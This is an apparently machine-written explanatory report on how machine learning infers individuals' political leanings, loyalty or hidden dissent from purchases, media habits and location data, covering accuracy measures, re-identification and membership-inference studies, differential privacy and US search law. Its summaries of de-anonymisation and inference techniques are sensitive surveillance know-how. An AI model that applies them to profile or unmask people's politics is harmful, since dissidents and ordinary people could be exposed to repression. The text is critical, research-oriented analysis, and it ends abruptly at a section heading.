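# Inferring political loyalty from everyday data with machine learning: accuracy, data markets and US law

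## What is being inferred and how success is measured

Political inference means guessing a person's politics from other facts about them. Social scientists have long done this with survey answers and categories such as age, race and income. Machine learning programs find patterns in known examples and apply them to new cases. They extend the practice to digital traces, the records people leave when they use phones, cards, websites and apps. A model can guess a person's politics from these records because shopping, browsing, writing and movement all correlate with politics to some degree.

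Governments can get many of the same records. In the United States, agencies can demand them from the companies that keep them or buy them from data brokers, which collect and sell data about people they have no direct relationship with. Under the third-party doctrine, the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches generally doesn't cover information that people give to others, such as a bank. In *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), however, a Supreme Court majority refused to apply that rule to phone location records. How much these records reveal about a person's politics depends on what a model predicts and how often it is right.

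### Four different targets

Most published research predicts political leaning, meaning party preference or a position on a left-right scale. The known answers usually come from a survey or from behaviour that stands in for one. *LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* (2026) classed users of the discussion site Reddit as partisans according to their standing in partisan forums. Five annotators who independently judged the users' alignment matched those classifications 85% of the time on average, and their majority vote matched 92% of the time. *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes* (2026) used a looser stand-in. It scored contributors to a crowd-written fact-checking system by which party's authors they habitually defended or attacked, and described the score as a proxy for bias in behaviour, not a measure of declared beliefs.

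Political loyalty, in the sense of support for a particular government, leader or ruling party, is narrower. A lifelong Republican voter can detest a Republican president. Loyalty also differs from agreement with any one policy. The LSE's *Do Russians tell the truth when they say they support the war* (2022) describes a survey experiment that found less private support for the invasion of Ukraine than opinion polls showed, but warns that opposing the war is not the same as opposing Vladimir Putin, whose high support might well be real.

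Being at a protest does not establish what someone believes. In *Chatrie*, the justices considered Location History, a Google service that logs a phone's position about every two minutes. The majority noted that even two hours of this data would let officers target a one-off event such as a political rally. The government had argued that short stretches of location data reveal little, since a single stop does not by itself explain the reason for it. Whatever its merits in law, that argument has some force for inferring beliefs, because the owner of a phone recorded in the crowd may be a marcher, a counter-protester, a reporter or someone who works across the street.

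Hidden dissent is opposition that a person conceals. *Strategic Analysis of Dissent and Self-Censorship* (2025) presents a mathematical model in which people decide how much opposition to show by weighing their desire to dissent and their boldness against the punishment they expect. Two people in such a model can behave identically, one because she is content and the other because she is afraid. A security service can already read what people say openly but cannot easily tell these two apart, so hidden dissent is probably what a repressive state would most want to infer. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) gave an early warning that classifiers built from a handful of examples could find political dissent in large volumes of text and so make censorship cheaper. That task is easier, but it works only on people who have written something down.

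Nobody has a register of hidden dissenters to train a model on. The nearest thing is an estimate of how many there are, which survey researchers get from list experiments. Frye, Gehlbach and colleagues (2022) described the ones they ran in Russia in a memo for PONARS Eurasia, an academic network. They showed one random group the names of three politicians and another group the same three names plus Putin's, and asked only how many of the politicians each person supported. In January 2015 the averages were 1.11 and 1.92. The difference, 0.81, put Putin's support at 81%, not far from the 86% who declared it when asked directly.

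In 2020 and 2021 the same method produced figures 9 to 23 points below the direct answers, which looks like fear. But the team also ran the experiment on Fidel Castro, about whom few Russians had anything to hide, and his support was 34% by list against 56% by direct question. The lists apparently undercounted support for reasons unrelated to repression, which the team could not fully explain. *Do Chinese Citizens Conceal Opposition to the CCP in Surveys?* reports a wider gap in China, where support for the Chinese Communist Party exceeded 90% on direct questions but fell to between 50% and 70% in list experiments. The researchers attribute the gap to fear of repression and treat even the lower figures as an upper bound on support, though the Russian results are a reason to be careful about the gap's exact size. List experiments generally conceal which respondent supports whom, so people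 may answer honestly, but the answers cannot be used to train a model to identify individuals.

### Two meanings of "aggregated"

Lawyers and privacy advocates often worry about aggregated data, while companies offer aggregation as a reassurance. They mean different things by the word.

Aggregation can mean combining many records about one person. Justice Sonia Sotomayor was concerned with this kind in *United States v. Jones*, a 2012 case about a GPS tracker on a car, when she asked whether people expect their movements to be "recorded and aggregated" in a way that lets the government learn their political and religious beliefs. A few months of trips may reveal a good deal about someone even if each trip reveals little.

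In the other sense, aggregation produces counts over many people, such as an election result. Accuracy is much easier to achieve at this level because errors about individuals cancel out in a total. *Large Language Models as Implicit Sociological Models* (2026) used language models to simulate the votes of Czech voters from their demographic profiles. The best models' vote shares for each party differed from the official results by about 2.5 percentage points on average, comparable to a good pre-election poll. Suppose that 600 of a town's 1,000 voters back one party. A model given only this proportion gets the total exactly right, but if it guesses that party for every voter, it gets 400 people wrong. Good totals are therefore weak evidence that anyone can identify a particular voter's choice.

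### How researchers train and test a model

A feature is an input to a model, such as a person's age or whether she bought a certain magazine. A label is the known answer that the model learns from, such as the party she named in a survey. During training, an algorithm adjusts the model until its predictions from the features match the labels as closely as possible. A model with hundreds of features and only a few hundred people to learn from can fit chance patterns in that sample, so a good score on the training data is weak evidence that it will predict well for other people.

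Researchers therefore leave some people out of the training data and judge the model by its score on this hold-out data. The political scientists Kim and Zilinsky (2022), in *Division Does Not Imply Predictability*, trained on 80% of survey respondents and tested on the other 20%. The economists Bertrand and Kamenica (2020), in *Coming apart?*, held out 30%. When they used social attitudes to separate liberals from conservatives, they drew a balanced sample of 552 people for each survey year, half from each side, and repeated the exercise 500 times with fresh draws so that the result would not depend on a single split.

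### What the scores mean

Suppose a model tries to find the supporters of one party among 1,000 people. The numbers here are invented.

| | Model flags as supporter | Model does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supporters | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Non-supporters | 160 | 640 | 800 |
| Total | 280 | 720 | 1,000 |

The base rate, the share of the population that truly belongs to the target group, is 20%. The model gets 120 + 640 people right, for a plain accuracy of 76%, but a model that never flagged anybody would score 80%. To avoid this problem, *Unpacking the Eye of the Beholder* (2026), which classifies images by political perspective, reports accuracy on whichever class is harder to predict. In the table, that class is the supporters, at 60%.

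Accuracy at even odds deals with the same problem by measuring how often the model would be right if both groups were equally common, so that chance gives 50%. This model correctly identifies 60% of supporters and 80% of non-supporters, so with 500 of each it would get 300 + 400 right, or 70%. Bertrand and Kamenica use this measure, which makes results from different studies easier to compare.

Precision is the share of flagged people who belong to the group, here 120 of 280, or 43%. More than half of the people this model flags do not support the party, and that share would grow if supporters were rarer. Recall is the share of the group's members whom the model finds, here 120 of 200, or 60%. The F1 score combines the two as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which comes to 0.50. Because precision depends on the base rate, F1 does too, so an F1 score from a balanced test set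 is a poor guide to how a model would do in a population where the group is small.

The last measure, AUC, can't be calculated from the table, which records only yes-or-no decisions. Most models first give each person a score and then flag everyone above a cut-off. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random member of the group above a random non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. It depends on neither the cut-off nor the base rate. AUC and accuracy can also change differently over time. In Kim and Zilinsky's data, models' accuracy at predicting votes from demographics showed no significant trend across seven decades, while their AUC rose by about 0.002 a year. The models became somewhat better at ranking voters, but not noticeably more accurate at classifying them with the usual 50% cut-off.

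### The baseline to beat

A digital trace adds information about a person's politics only if it improves on a prediction made from a few basic facts about them. Kim and Zilinsky measured how accurate such basic predictions are, using voter surveys from the American National Election Studies from 1952 to 2020. Their models used age, gender, race, education and income to correctly predict 63.9% of two-party presidential votes and 63.4% of party identities among people outside the training data. Adding religion, marital status, region and other traits raised the figures to 67.4% and 67.2%. Logistic regression, a simpler statistical method, did about as well as the machine learning method, so the demographics, rather than the algorithm, seem to limit accuracy.

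These modest figures somewhat overstate accuracy because they leave out people who chose neither major party. When Kim and Zilinsky added independents as a third category, accuracy on party identity dropped to 56.2%. Also, 50% is not always the right comparison, since guessing the winner for every voter will beat it in a landslide year.

The average also hides large differences between groups. In *Identity isn't everything*, Tomkins, Rothschild and colleagues (2025) used race, age, gender and education to classify respondents to the 2020 election survey as Democrats, Republicans or independents. The F1 scores were 0.61 for Democrats and 0.58 for Republicans, which they judged only slightly better than chance. Black Democrats were easy to identify. The F1 score for Black Republicans was very low, as one would expect, because a model that relies on race does worst on people who depart from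 their group's usual politics. In a separate survey of about 2,000 people, the researchers also asked respondents which of their own groups they cared about and whose fortunes they felt tied to. F1 reached 0.67 for both parties when the model used those answers and a longer list of demographic traits.

*Have the US Partisans Become More Predictable?*, a conference paper from August 2026, analyzed the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American adults, with a method that combines many decision trees. With about 185 variables on average, the AUC for telling Democrats from Republicans rose from 0.692 in 1988 to 0.915 in 2024. AUC is not on the same scale as Kim and Zilinsky's percentages, but it can be roughly converted. If each party's scores follow a bell curve of the same width, these AUCs correspond to about 64% and 83% accuracy in a sample split evenly between the parties.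 By this estimate, the survey variables did no better than five demographic facts in 1988 but far better by 2024.

Most of the difference comes from the variables used. The survey covers lifestyle, taste, social position and political attitudes, and the researchers found that specific attitudes contributed most to the predictions. A person's views on contested issues come close to revealing their party, more so as the parties have diverged on those issues. Bertrand and Kamenica found the same rise in their analysis of the survey, even after removing the questions about party and past votes. Attitudes distinguished liberals from conservatives 68.5% of the time in 1976, 74.2% in 1996 and 81.0% in 2016. In 2016, questions on marriage, sex and abortion alone gave 75.2% accuracy.

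Prediction is even easier when a feature nearly repeats the label. When Kim and Zilinsky added party identity to the demographics in their models, accuracy in predicting votes generally reached at least 90% from 1996 onwards. *Learning from Convenience Samples* (2025) reports that scrambling the party-identity answers in a vote-prediction model reduced accuracy by about 31 percentage points, around four times the loss from scrambling age, the next most important feature. Because most respondents vote for the party they identify with, the paper also reports versions of its experiments without party identity. Purchase and movement data seldom include such answers, so the demographic figure of roughly 64% is a fairer benchmark for them. The attitude results show how well a model can do once people have stated their opinions.

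## How many weak clues add up to a prediction

### Why ordinary habits carry political information

Few purchases or trips are political acts, but the circumstances that shape people's habits also shape their political views. People tend to befriend others like themselves, a pattern sociologists call homophily, and they sort into neighbourhoods, jobs and congregations whose members often vote alike. Bertrand and Kamenica give fishing, hunting and the reality show *Duck Dynasty* as typical tastes of rural America, and yoga in the park and the sitcom *Modern Family* as urban ones. Rural Americans vote more Republican than city dwellers do, so a model may link fishing with Republicans mostly because fishing is more common in rural areas.

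*LLMs Can Infer Political Alignment from Online Conversations* also points to imitation, in which people notice which beliefs and habits go together among those around them and adopt the combination. Small chance differences can grow this way until a drink or a musical taste marks a political group. Brands and celebrities sometimes become politicised too. When the study's language models guessed the politics of forum users, the words associated with high confidence included "Tesla" and "Taylor Swift" as well as "abortion" and "taxes". Associations like these can shift when a company's owner or a singer takes a side, and a model trained on older data will then make wrong predictions from them.

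### Adding up the clues

Suppose 55% of Republicans and 45% of Democrats own a barbecue (the numbers are invented). If both parties are equally common, someone who guesses "Republican" for owners and "Democrat" for everyone else is right 55% of the time. Learning that a person owns a barbecue multiplies the odds that they are a Republican by 55/45, or about 1.22, and learning that they don't own one divides the odds by the same number.

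If the clues are independent, their ratios multiply, so their logarithms add:

log-odds after all clues = starting log-odds + log(ratio for clue 1) + log(ratio for clue 2) + …

Each clue as strong as the barbecue raises or lowers the log-odds of being a Republican by 0.20, using natural logarithms. A person with 14 such clues pointing to the Republicans and 7 to the Democrats has a net score of 7 × 0.20 = 1.4. If the odds were even at the start, that score means odds of about 4 to 1, or an 80% chance of being a Republican. In a town where only 20% of people are Republicans, the starting log-odds are −1.39, and the same 21 clues raise the chance only to about 50%.

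When every clue is equally strong, adding log-odds gives the same answer as a majority vote. The table shows how often the vote is right at even odds. The figures in the last column are approximate.

| Clues, each right 55% of the time | Majority right if the clues are independent | Majority right if any two clues have a correlation of 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 55% |
| 21 | 68% | 63% |
| 101 | 84% | 66% |
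| 1,001 | 99.9% | 67% |

The middle column shows why people worry that trivial records could reveal almost anyone's politics. Real records behave more like the last column. Clues are independent here if, among members of the same party, knowing one doesn't help predict another. Barbecues and pickup trucks aren't independent because both are more common in the countryside, so a truck adds less information once the barbecue is known. If every pair of clues has correlation r, then n clues are worth n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones, which can never exceed 1/r. At a correlation of 0.05, a million clues are worth no more than 20 independent ones.

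Human judges show the same effect. Five independent judges who were each right 85% of the time would reach 97% by majority vote. The five annotators of Reddit users were also right 85% of the time on average, but together they reached only 92%, presumably because the same ambiguous comments misled several of them. Errors in the labels may also explain some of the shortfall.

Television is similar. In 2009 the programme that best separated liberals from conservatives was *The O'Reilly Factor*, a talk show on Fox News. In Bertrand and Kamenica's data, knowing whether a person watched it predicted their ideology with 57% accuracy, and knowing every show they watched raised that to 71%. About 15 independent clues, each as accurate as that one show, would together also reach 71%.

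Statistical methods can allow for overlap between clues. Logistic regression, for instance, also adds up weighted clues, but it learns all the weights together, so two clues that carry the same information split the weight instead of counting twice. This keeps double counting from making the model overconfident, but it doesn't add information that the records lack.

### The ceiling on accuracy

The total variation distance measures how much information the records hold. To compute it, list every pattern of records that a person could have, such as every possible combination of shows watched. For each pattern, take the difference between its share in one group and its share in the other, ignoring the sign. Add up the differences and halve the total. The result is 0 if the groups are identical and 1 if they have no pattern in common. It sets a limit on every possible model:

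best accuracy at even odds = 1/2 + 1/2 × total variation distance

The formula follows from how an ideal model would predict. For each pattern, it would pick the group that shows the pattern more often, so it would be wrong only about members of the other group who share it. For a single yes-or-no clue, the distance is the gap between the shares of each group that have it. The barbecue's gap of 0.10 gives an accuracy of 55%. An accuracy of 57% from *The O'Reilly Factor* means that the shares of conservatives and liberals who watched it differed by 14 percentage points.

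An accuracy of 71% corresponds to a distance of 0.42, so the viewing habits of liberals and conservatives overlapped by 58%. No method could reliably sort people in the overlap from those habits alone. The true distance could be larger, since a model trained on a limited sample may miss some real patterns. A better algorithm can find those patterns, but its accuracy can't exceed the limit set by the true distance. That limit rises only when someone adds records that separate people who looked alike before.

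The accuracy ceiling is also an average. A model can give nearly certain predictions for a few people with very distinctive habits while doing little better than a coin toss on many others.

### Joining records to one person

A model can combine clues only if they are linked to the same person. Companies usually link records through a shared identifier, such as a phone number, email address or card number. This linking is the concern behind the mosaic theory in Fourth Amendment law, which holds that many small observations can together amount to a search.

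Companies and public bodies that share such data often replace names with random codes. The code links each person's records, and the combination can be as distinctive as a name. In *Unique in the Crowd*, de Montjoye, Hidalgo and colleagues (2013) studied fifteen months of phone location data for 1.5 million people, which gave each person's position by the hour, to the nearest antenna. Four points, each a place and a time, were enough to single out 95% of people.

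De Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues (2015), in *Unique in the shopping mall*, found much the same for card purchases. Their data covered three months of transactions by 1.1 million people in 10,000 shops, with no names or account numbers. They picked a few purchases at random from each person's history and counted how many people in the data had made all of them. Knowing the shop and day of four purchases was enough to single out 90% of people. Knowing the approximate price as well raised the risk of being singled out by 22% on average. When the researchers blurred the data by grouping shops into clusters of 350 and dates into 15-day windows, four purchases with rough prices singled out fewer than 15% of people, but ten purchases still singled out more than 80%.

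Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer (2018), in *How to Avoid Reidentification with Proper Anonymization*, objected that being unique in a dataset is different from being identified. The 2015 study's card data covered only part of a country's population, so a person who is unique in the sample may match someone outside it. An outsider must also link the unique record to a source that contains names. They argued that the study had blurred the data poorly, and recommended k-anonymity, which makes each record indistinguishable from at least k − 1 others on every attribute an outsider might know. On a synthetic version of nearly 4 million Californian hospital records, this method left no certain matches, and a guess within a group was right 1/k of the time.

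The method is harder to apply to long behavioural records, because an outsider might know any of the hundreds of data points in them. Blurring all of those points enough that each record matches at least one other can make the data much less useful.

The objection about samples led to a direct test. The privacy researcher Khaled El Emam had estimated that four points would single out only 1% of people in a dataset of about 20 million. *The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) tested his method on phone data for a million people. From a sample of 200,000, the method predicted that two points would single out 30% of the million, but the true figure was about 70%. The method had assumed that everyone who was not unique matched exactly one other person, which gives the lowest possible estimate.

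For a population of 60 million, their statistical model estimates that four points single out 93% of people. A more cautious calculation with fewer assumptions gives a minimum of only 22% for four points, but 87% for five. The lower figures matter because results vary with the data. *Re-Identification Risk versus Data Utility for Aggregated Mobility Research* found that four points singled out nearly 75% of frequent callers in phone records from Shenzhen, and that more points raised this only to about 80%.

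Trip records without names can still be linked to a person. *Stop the Open Data Bus, We Want to Get Off* (2019) describes how two of its co-authors looked for their own travel cards in a release of such records from Melbourne. One boarding time from the first researcher's account matched 48 cards, and adding a second left only his own. For the other researcher, the second time cut the number from 59 to one. They already knew their own trips, but a colleague or travelling companion could also know two of them.

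The known facts don't have to come from the same period as the dataset. Tournier and de Montjoye (2022), in *Expanding the attack surface*, trained a model to recognise habits that persist over time. Given five weeks of a person's phone locations, it identified that person 79% of the time in ten earlier weeks of data on 500,000 people. Among 85,000 online grocery shoppers, whose data contained no locations, it succeeded 65% of the time. When the researchers shifted each phone location by a random distance averaging 600 metres, accuracy fell only to 71%. These results apply only when the person is in the dataset, which an outsider often wouldn't know.

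These success rates don't apply to every kind of record. Rocher, Hendrickx and de Montjoye (2025), in *A scaling law to model the effectiveness of identification techniques*, derived a formula for how matching gets worse as the number of candidates grows. Under this formula, a technique that finds the right person 99% of the time among 100 people and 80% among 1,000 would succeed about 21% of the time among 10,000. Matching by location traces has stayed accurate in large populations, but matching by writing style or lists of phone apps has not. Pseudonymous political writing is therefore harder to link to a person's name than a record of their movements.

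### Counts over many people

Researchers have found two ways in which published totals alone, such as the number of phones near each antenna in each hour, can reveal information about individuals, even though no row of the data describes one person.

The first is membership inference, or working out whether a particular person is among those counted. This matters if belonging to the group is sensitive. Hourly location counts for the users of a political party's app, for example, could reveal that a given person uses the app. Pyrgelis, Troncoso and De Cristofaro (2017), in *Knock Knock, Who's There?*, tested membership inference on data from London travel cards and San Francisco taxis. They assumed an attacker who knew the movements of some people, including the target. The attacker built many artificial groups with and without the target, computed the counts for each, and trained a classifier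 to tell the two apart.

For groups of 100 London travellers, the best classifier reached an average AUC of 0.83, but for groups of 1,000 it did little better than chance. When the attacker had seen three earlier weeks of counts for the same groups, and knew which ones included the target, the AUC was 0.99 even for groups of 9,500. Commuters were easy targets because they repeat the same trips. Taxi routes vary with the customers, and under the same conditions the best classifier reached an AUC of only 0.57 for groups of 500 taxis.

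*A Zero Auxiliary Knowledge Membership Inference Attack on Aggregate Location Data* (Guan, Cretu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that does not need a large stock of other people's movements to train on, because it generates artificial people from the published counts. On untreated counts covering 1,000 people, it reached an AUC of 0.99 in two datasets. It works partly because, if the published count for a place and hour is zero, anyone known to have been there then cannot be in the group. The attacker must already know some of the target's movements, so the method can confirm that someone belongs to a group but does not reveal where an unknown person went.

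The second kind of leak would reveal people's movements. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, tried to reconstruct individual paths using only the number of phones at each antenna over time. They relied on three regularities: people mostly stay put at night, they move continuously by day, and each person's days resemble one another but differ from other people's. They used these patterns to link the counts from one moment to the next, and recovered 73% to 91% of people's location points in data on 100,000 phone subscribers and 15,500 users of an app in a Chinese city.

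The original data were not public. In *Demystifying Trajectory Recovery From Ash*, D'Silva, Shahi and colleagues (2024) rebuilt the method and tested it on two open datasets, where it got at most 41% of points right. An improved version reached 54% for people in Beijing and 32% for taxis in Porto. They concluded that the leak is real but that the original figures probably overstate it. Their test was also limited, because it covered about 40 people and 197 taxis and they had to fill long gaps by repeating the last known location. Even a perfectly rebuilt path has no name attached, so an attacker would still have to identify its owner.

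Adding random noise to the counts can provably limit what they reveal about individuals. Under the standard guarantee, differential privacy at level ε, no published result is more than e^ε times as likely with one dataset as with another that differs in a single record. Publication can therefore shift an observer's log-odds that a given record is in the data by at most ε. At ε = 1, an observer who starts at even odds can reach at most 73% certainty. At ε = 10, the limit is above 99.99%, so the guarantee offers almost no protection.

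Privacy depends on what counts as a "record" as well as on ε. Some publishers add only enough noise to hide a single visit, but one person may make hundreds of visits, and the small amounts each one reveals add up just as political clues do. With this kind of noise at ε = 1, Guan and colleagues still identified members with an AUC above 0.9 in both datasets. When the noise was large enough to hide everything a person did in a day, an ε of 1 or less pushed the AUC below 0.55, close to guessing. Replacing small counts with zeros also worked when they removed every count of five or less, but this erased 99% of the non-zero entries.

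Hiding more of a person's activity requires more noise, which makes the counts less useful. Pyrgelis and colleagues measured this loss of accuracy for 9,500 London travellers. With the standard method, hiding a traveller's whole week at ε = 1 produced an average error about 80 times the size of the true count. Two methods designed for data over time cut the average error to between 40% and 70%. With less noise, at ε = 10, their error was only about 3%, but an attacker who had trained on similarly noisy data could then identify members almost as well as before. Small groups need as much noise as large ones, so the noise distorts their counts the most, as with the crowd at a minor rally.

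## Purchases and media habits

### What people say they buy and watch

Bertrand and Kamenica drew their shopping data from a commercial survey that sampled between 15,352 and 22,033 American adults each year from 1992 to 2016. An interviewer asked about income and other personal details, then left a long questionnaire for the household's main shopper. The answers produced 7,241 to 9,368 yes-or-no variables a year on products and brands, such as whether the household had used Grey Poupon mustard in the past six months or whether the respondent owned a dishwasher. Another 879 to 1,129 variables covered magazines, television programmes and films.

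Respondents also placed themselves on a five-point scale from very liberal to very conservative. The economists combined the two liberal answers into one group and the two conservative answers into another, and left out everyone who chose "middle of the road". Their results for income, race and gender run to 2016, but their ideology results cover only 1994 to 2009, because the number of people with no recorded ideology changed sharply after that.

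They combined three algorithms. An elastic net is a regression that shrinks the weights of weak predictors, many of them to zero. A regression tree sorts people through a series of questions, and a random forest averages many such trees. To weight the algorithms, they split the training data into five parts, predicted each part using each algorithm trained on the other four, and ran a regression to find the mix of predictions closest to the truth. Each year's balanced sample had 4,864 people, about 3,400 of them in the training data.

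The combined model distinguished liberals from conservatives with an accuracy in the low 70% range, based on everything a person reported buying, using or owning. Its accuracy showed no trend over the years and was about the same with products alone or brands alone. Answers to the same questionnaire predicted income and gender much more accurately, separating the top quarter of earners from the bottom quarter 85% to 89% of the time and women from men almost perfectly.

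No single purchase predicted ideology well. In 2009 the best product clue was whether someone owned a fishing rod, with owners more likely to be conservative. That gave 56.8% accuracy, and buying a novel, which suggested a liberal, gave 56.7%. The best brand clue was Starbucks, at 54.6%. In 2001 the strongest product clue was imported beer, which liberals were more likely to drink.

Television viewing predicted ideology with 71% accuracy in 2009, as noted above, about as well as the whole shopping basket did. The most predictive programme in 2001 was college football, at 53.8%, followed by the Academy Awards. By 2009 the top three were all Fox News programmes, led by *The O'Reilly Factor*. Part of that change may be due to the survey, which added cable shows in 2009. Overall, viewing predicted ideology no better in 2009 than in the mid-1990s. The gap between liberals' and conservatives' viewing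 narrowed during the 1990s and was mostly stable afterwards.

The low-70s figure could understate or overstate what shopping reveals. It could be an understatement because the model learned from only about 3,400 people a year, using more than 7,000 variables. Adding magazines and films to the television data made Bertrand and Kamenica's predictions worse, which shows that this kind of model can suffer from too many weak clues. The figure could be an overstatement because leaving out moderates made the task easier, as leaving out independents did for Kim and Zilinsky. If a third of adults were moderates (an invented share), a model that called everyone either liberal or conservative and was right about 71% of the rest would classify only 47% of all adults correctly. Leaving out moderates also makes it hard to compare the result with the roughly 64% accuracy of predicting party and vote from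 five demographic facts.

### From questionnaires to payment records

Survey answers differ from the purchase records that a shop or card company holds. In 2004, 76% of women in Bertrand and Kamenica's survey said they used lipstick or lip gloss. In a panel run by the research company Nielsen, whose members scanned the barcode of everything they bought, only 21% of women had bought lipstick that year. The survey counted things that people used or owned, while the panel counted only new purchases. The survey answers predicted gender almost perfectly, but the scanned purchases predicted it less accurately. The economists couldn't make the same comparison for ideology because the panel didn't record it.

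Very few published studies have measured how well real transactions reveal an individual's political views, because companies that hold payment records seldom know their customers' politics, and political surveys seldom include payment records.

In *Measuring risks inherent to our digital economies using Amazon purchase histories*, Berke, Pentland and colleagues (2025) used real purchase histories to predict other traits. They collected 1.8 million Amazon purchases from 4,248 volunteers who also answered a survey. The model's only input was which of 1,619 product categories each person had ever bought from. Its AUC was 0.91 for predicting whether someone was a woman, 0.87 for whether they were 55 or older and 0.81 for whether they were Black.

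Politics was not among the traits tested. A model could guess someone's age, race and gender from their purchases and use those guesses to predict their party, but it can't be more accurate than a prediction based on their actual age, race and gender.

In the Amazon study, some products strongly indicated a particular trait. Buying rolling papers, for example, multiplied the estimated odds of regular marijuana use in the household by more than 30. None of the products and brands that Bertrand and Kamenica list for ideology is nearly as strong an indicator.

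In the Amazon study, shared accounts also made predictions less accurate. The AUC for diabetes was only 0.61 for all participants, partly because the survey asked about the whole household, but 0.82 among those who lived alone and didn't share an account. A political model would presumably have the same problem with couples who vote differently but share a card.

In *Consuming Values*, Conway and Boxell (2026) used donations to attach political labels to card payments. Their data came from a large payment card company and covered about a fifth of US consumer spending from 2008 to March 2023. The records showed the date, amount and merchant of each payment, but didn't include names or the items bought. More than 30 million cards had been used to donate to political committees, charities and other non-profits with a clear side on issues such as gun control or LGBTQ rights. The economists sorted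 these causes into two clusters according to which ones the same people tended to support, and dropped the 0.7% of donors who gave to both.

The model then predicted a donor's cluster from whether the cardholder had ever paid each of 1,000 merchants, leaving out the donations that had supplied the labels. It also used facts about the cardholder's probable home county, including how the county voted, and, for some cards, age, gender and income from credit files. Conway and Boxell trained the model on 70% of the donors and tested it on the rest. They also tested each kind of information separately.

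| Information used | Accuracy at even odds | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Merchants paid | 81.7% | 0.904 |
| Home county | 66.0% | 0.722 |
| Credit file demographics | 52.5% | 0.546 |
| All three | 82.4% | 0.910 |

Credit file data existed for only 11% of cards, which probably explains why age, gender and income were such poor predictors here. The merchant data alone predicted nearly as well as all the data combined.

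An accuracy of 82% is well above what Bertrand and Kamenica got from questionnaires. The card model learned from more than 20 million people, with up to fifteen years of payments from each, so some of the improvement is probably real. But the test was also easier, because people who give money to a cause tend to hold firmer views than those who don't, and their spending may be more distinctive too. The 45 predictors that Conway and Boxell list as most influential include ordinary places such as bookshops, car parks, hunting shops and a steakhouse chain, but also a pro-gun membership organisation, a reproductive healthcare charity and a category called "Other Political Organizations". The 82% therefore reflects both ordinary shopping and payments that come close to political statements. It also measures political leaning on social issues, not loyalty to a particular president.

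Most cardholders had made no such donation. To rank them, the researchers assumed that spending was linked to views in a similar way for donors and non-donors. They trusted the resulting ranking more than the probabilities. The model's predictions clustered less at the two extremes for non-donors than for donors.

The researchers did find some evidence that the model ranked non-donors in the right order. They split non-donors into ten equal groups, from most to least likely to agree with a company's controversial public stance, and compared how spending there changed in each group and among donors on each side. For a stance that a quarter of consumers had heard about, spending rose by about 9% in the non-donor group most likely to agree and fell by about 6% in the group most likely to disagree. The changes followed the predicted order across all twelve groups. This is good evidence that the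 ranking carries over to non-donors on average, across groups of millions of cards, but it doesn't measure how often the model is right about an individual non-donor. Measuring that would take a sample of non-donors whose views the researchers knew from another source, such as a survey.

### Predicting places and predicting people

Because county election results are public, researchers can test whether sales predict votes without knowing any shopper's politics. In *Can patterns of household purchases predict the outcome of US presidential elections?*, Crowe, Gmeiner and Ille (2024) used supermarket scanner data to fit a model linking each county's 2016 result to changes in sales of various products in the six months before the election. Given the 2020 sales figures, the model correctly predicted the winner in 86.47% of 2,602 counties.

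That number is less impressive when compared with simpler forecasts. Fewer than 100 of the country's roughly 3,100 counties switched parties between 2016 and 2020. Even if all of them were among the study's 2,602 counties, predicting that each county would vote as it had in 2016 would have been right at least 96% of the time. Guessing "Republican" everywhere would also have done well, because Donald Trump carried more than four-fifths of all counties in 2020. The study does show that sales carry some political information, since its 2020 forecast relied on them, but anyone who wants to predict a county's vote can look up its past results.

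County forecasts are even less useful for predicting an individual shopper's politics. Imagine two counties with 1,000 voters each, where every voter chooses one of the two main parties.

| | County A | County B |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 700 | 300 |
| Oat milk buyers | 400 | 100 |
| Democrats among the buyers | 280 | 30 |

Oat milk sells better in the Democratic county, so a model based on sales calls both counties correctly. The same clue is less accurate for individuals. Guessing "Democrat" for each buyer and "Republican" for everyone else is right for 1,120 of the 2,000 voters, or 56%. Even this small advantage comes entirely from geography, because buyers in each county vote for the two parties in the same proportions as their neighbours. Guessing each county's majority party for everyone who lives there would be right 70% of the time, and knowing who buys oat milk wouldn't improve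 on that. In real data, buyers could even be more Republican than their neighbours within each county, and county sales totals wouldn't show it.

Conway and Boxell's county model used data on each county's voting, age mix, racial make-up and degree of urbanisation, but it placed only 66% of donors on the correct political side. Their model of individual payments did much better because it had information about differences between neighbours.

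Studies based on individual records can also describe places. In *Purchase Patterns, Socioeconomic Status, and Political Inclination*, Dong, Jahani and colleagues (2020) analysed millions of credit card transactions by tens of thousands of people in two countries. They reported that spending patterns were strongly correlated with socioeconomic status and political inclination, and suggested that card data could track both over time.

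The review *Computational Socioeconomics* (2019) describes the comparison with socioeconomic status in what appears to be the same research. The team measured how varied people's purchases were with Shannon entropy, which is higher when purchases are spread more evenly across different options. They then compared each district's average score with its socioeconomic status and found a correlation of 0.77 in a European country and 0.53 in a Latin American one. Districts with more varied spending therefore tended to be better off, but residents of the same district can still differ widely in income and politics. A strong correlation with political inclination also doesn't show how often a guess about one cardholder would be right.

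The marketing researchers Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl studied which brands attract liberals and which attract conservatives. According to Columbia Business School's *what you buy could reveal how you vote*, they used public data from more than 150 million Twitter accounts and inferred each user's politics from the political accounts that the user followed. They then worked out the political mix of each brand's followers and concluded that Americans had become more polarised in what they buy as well as in how they vote. However, their data record whom people follow, and people may follow brands they don't buy.

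Other researchers now use these scores as a proxy for the politics of a company's customers. *Corporate Stances on Societal Issues in the US* (2026) does so, but it measures employees' politics much more directly, by matching individual LinkedIn profiles to voter records. Customers are harder to match because companies don't publish lists of them. A score based on followers may describe a brand's public image fairly well but its buyers poorly, since many of them may follow no brands.

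## Likes, follows and browsing histories

To sort brands by politics, Schoenmueller, Netzer and Stahl first had to guess the politics of Twitter users from the accounts those users followed. Other researchers have made similar guesses from the pages people like, the forums they post in and the websites they visit. Published scores for these guesses range from barely above chance to more than 90%. Differences in method explain some of that range, but differences in who the models were tested on explain more.

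### Likes on Facebook

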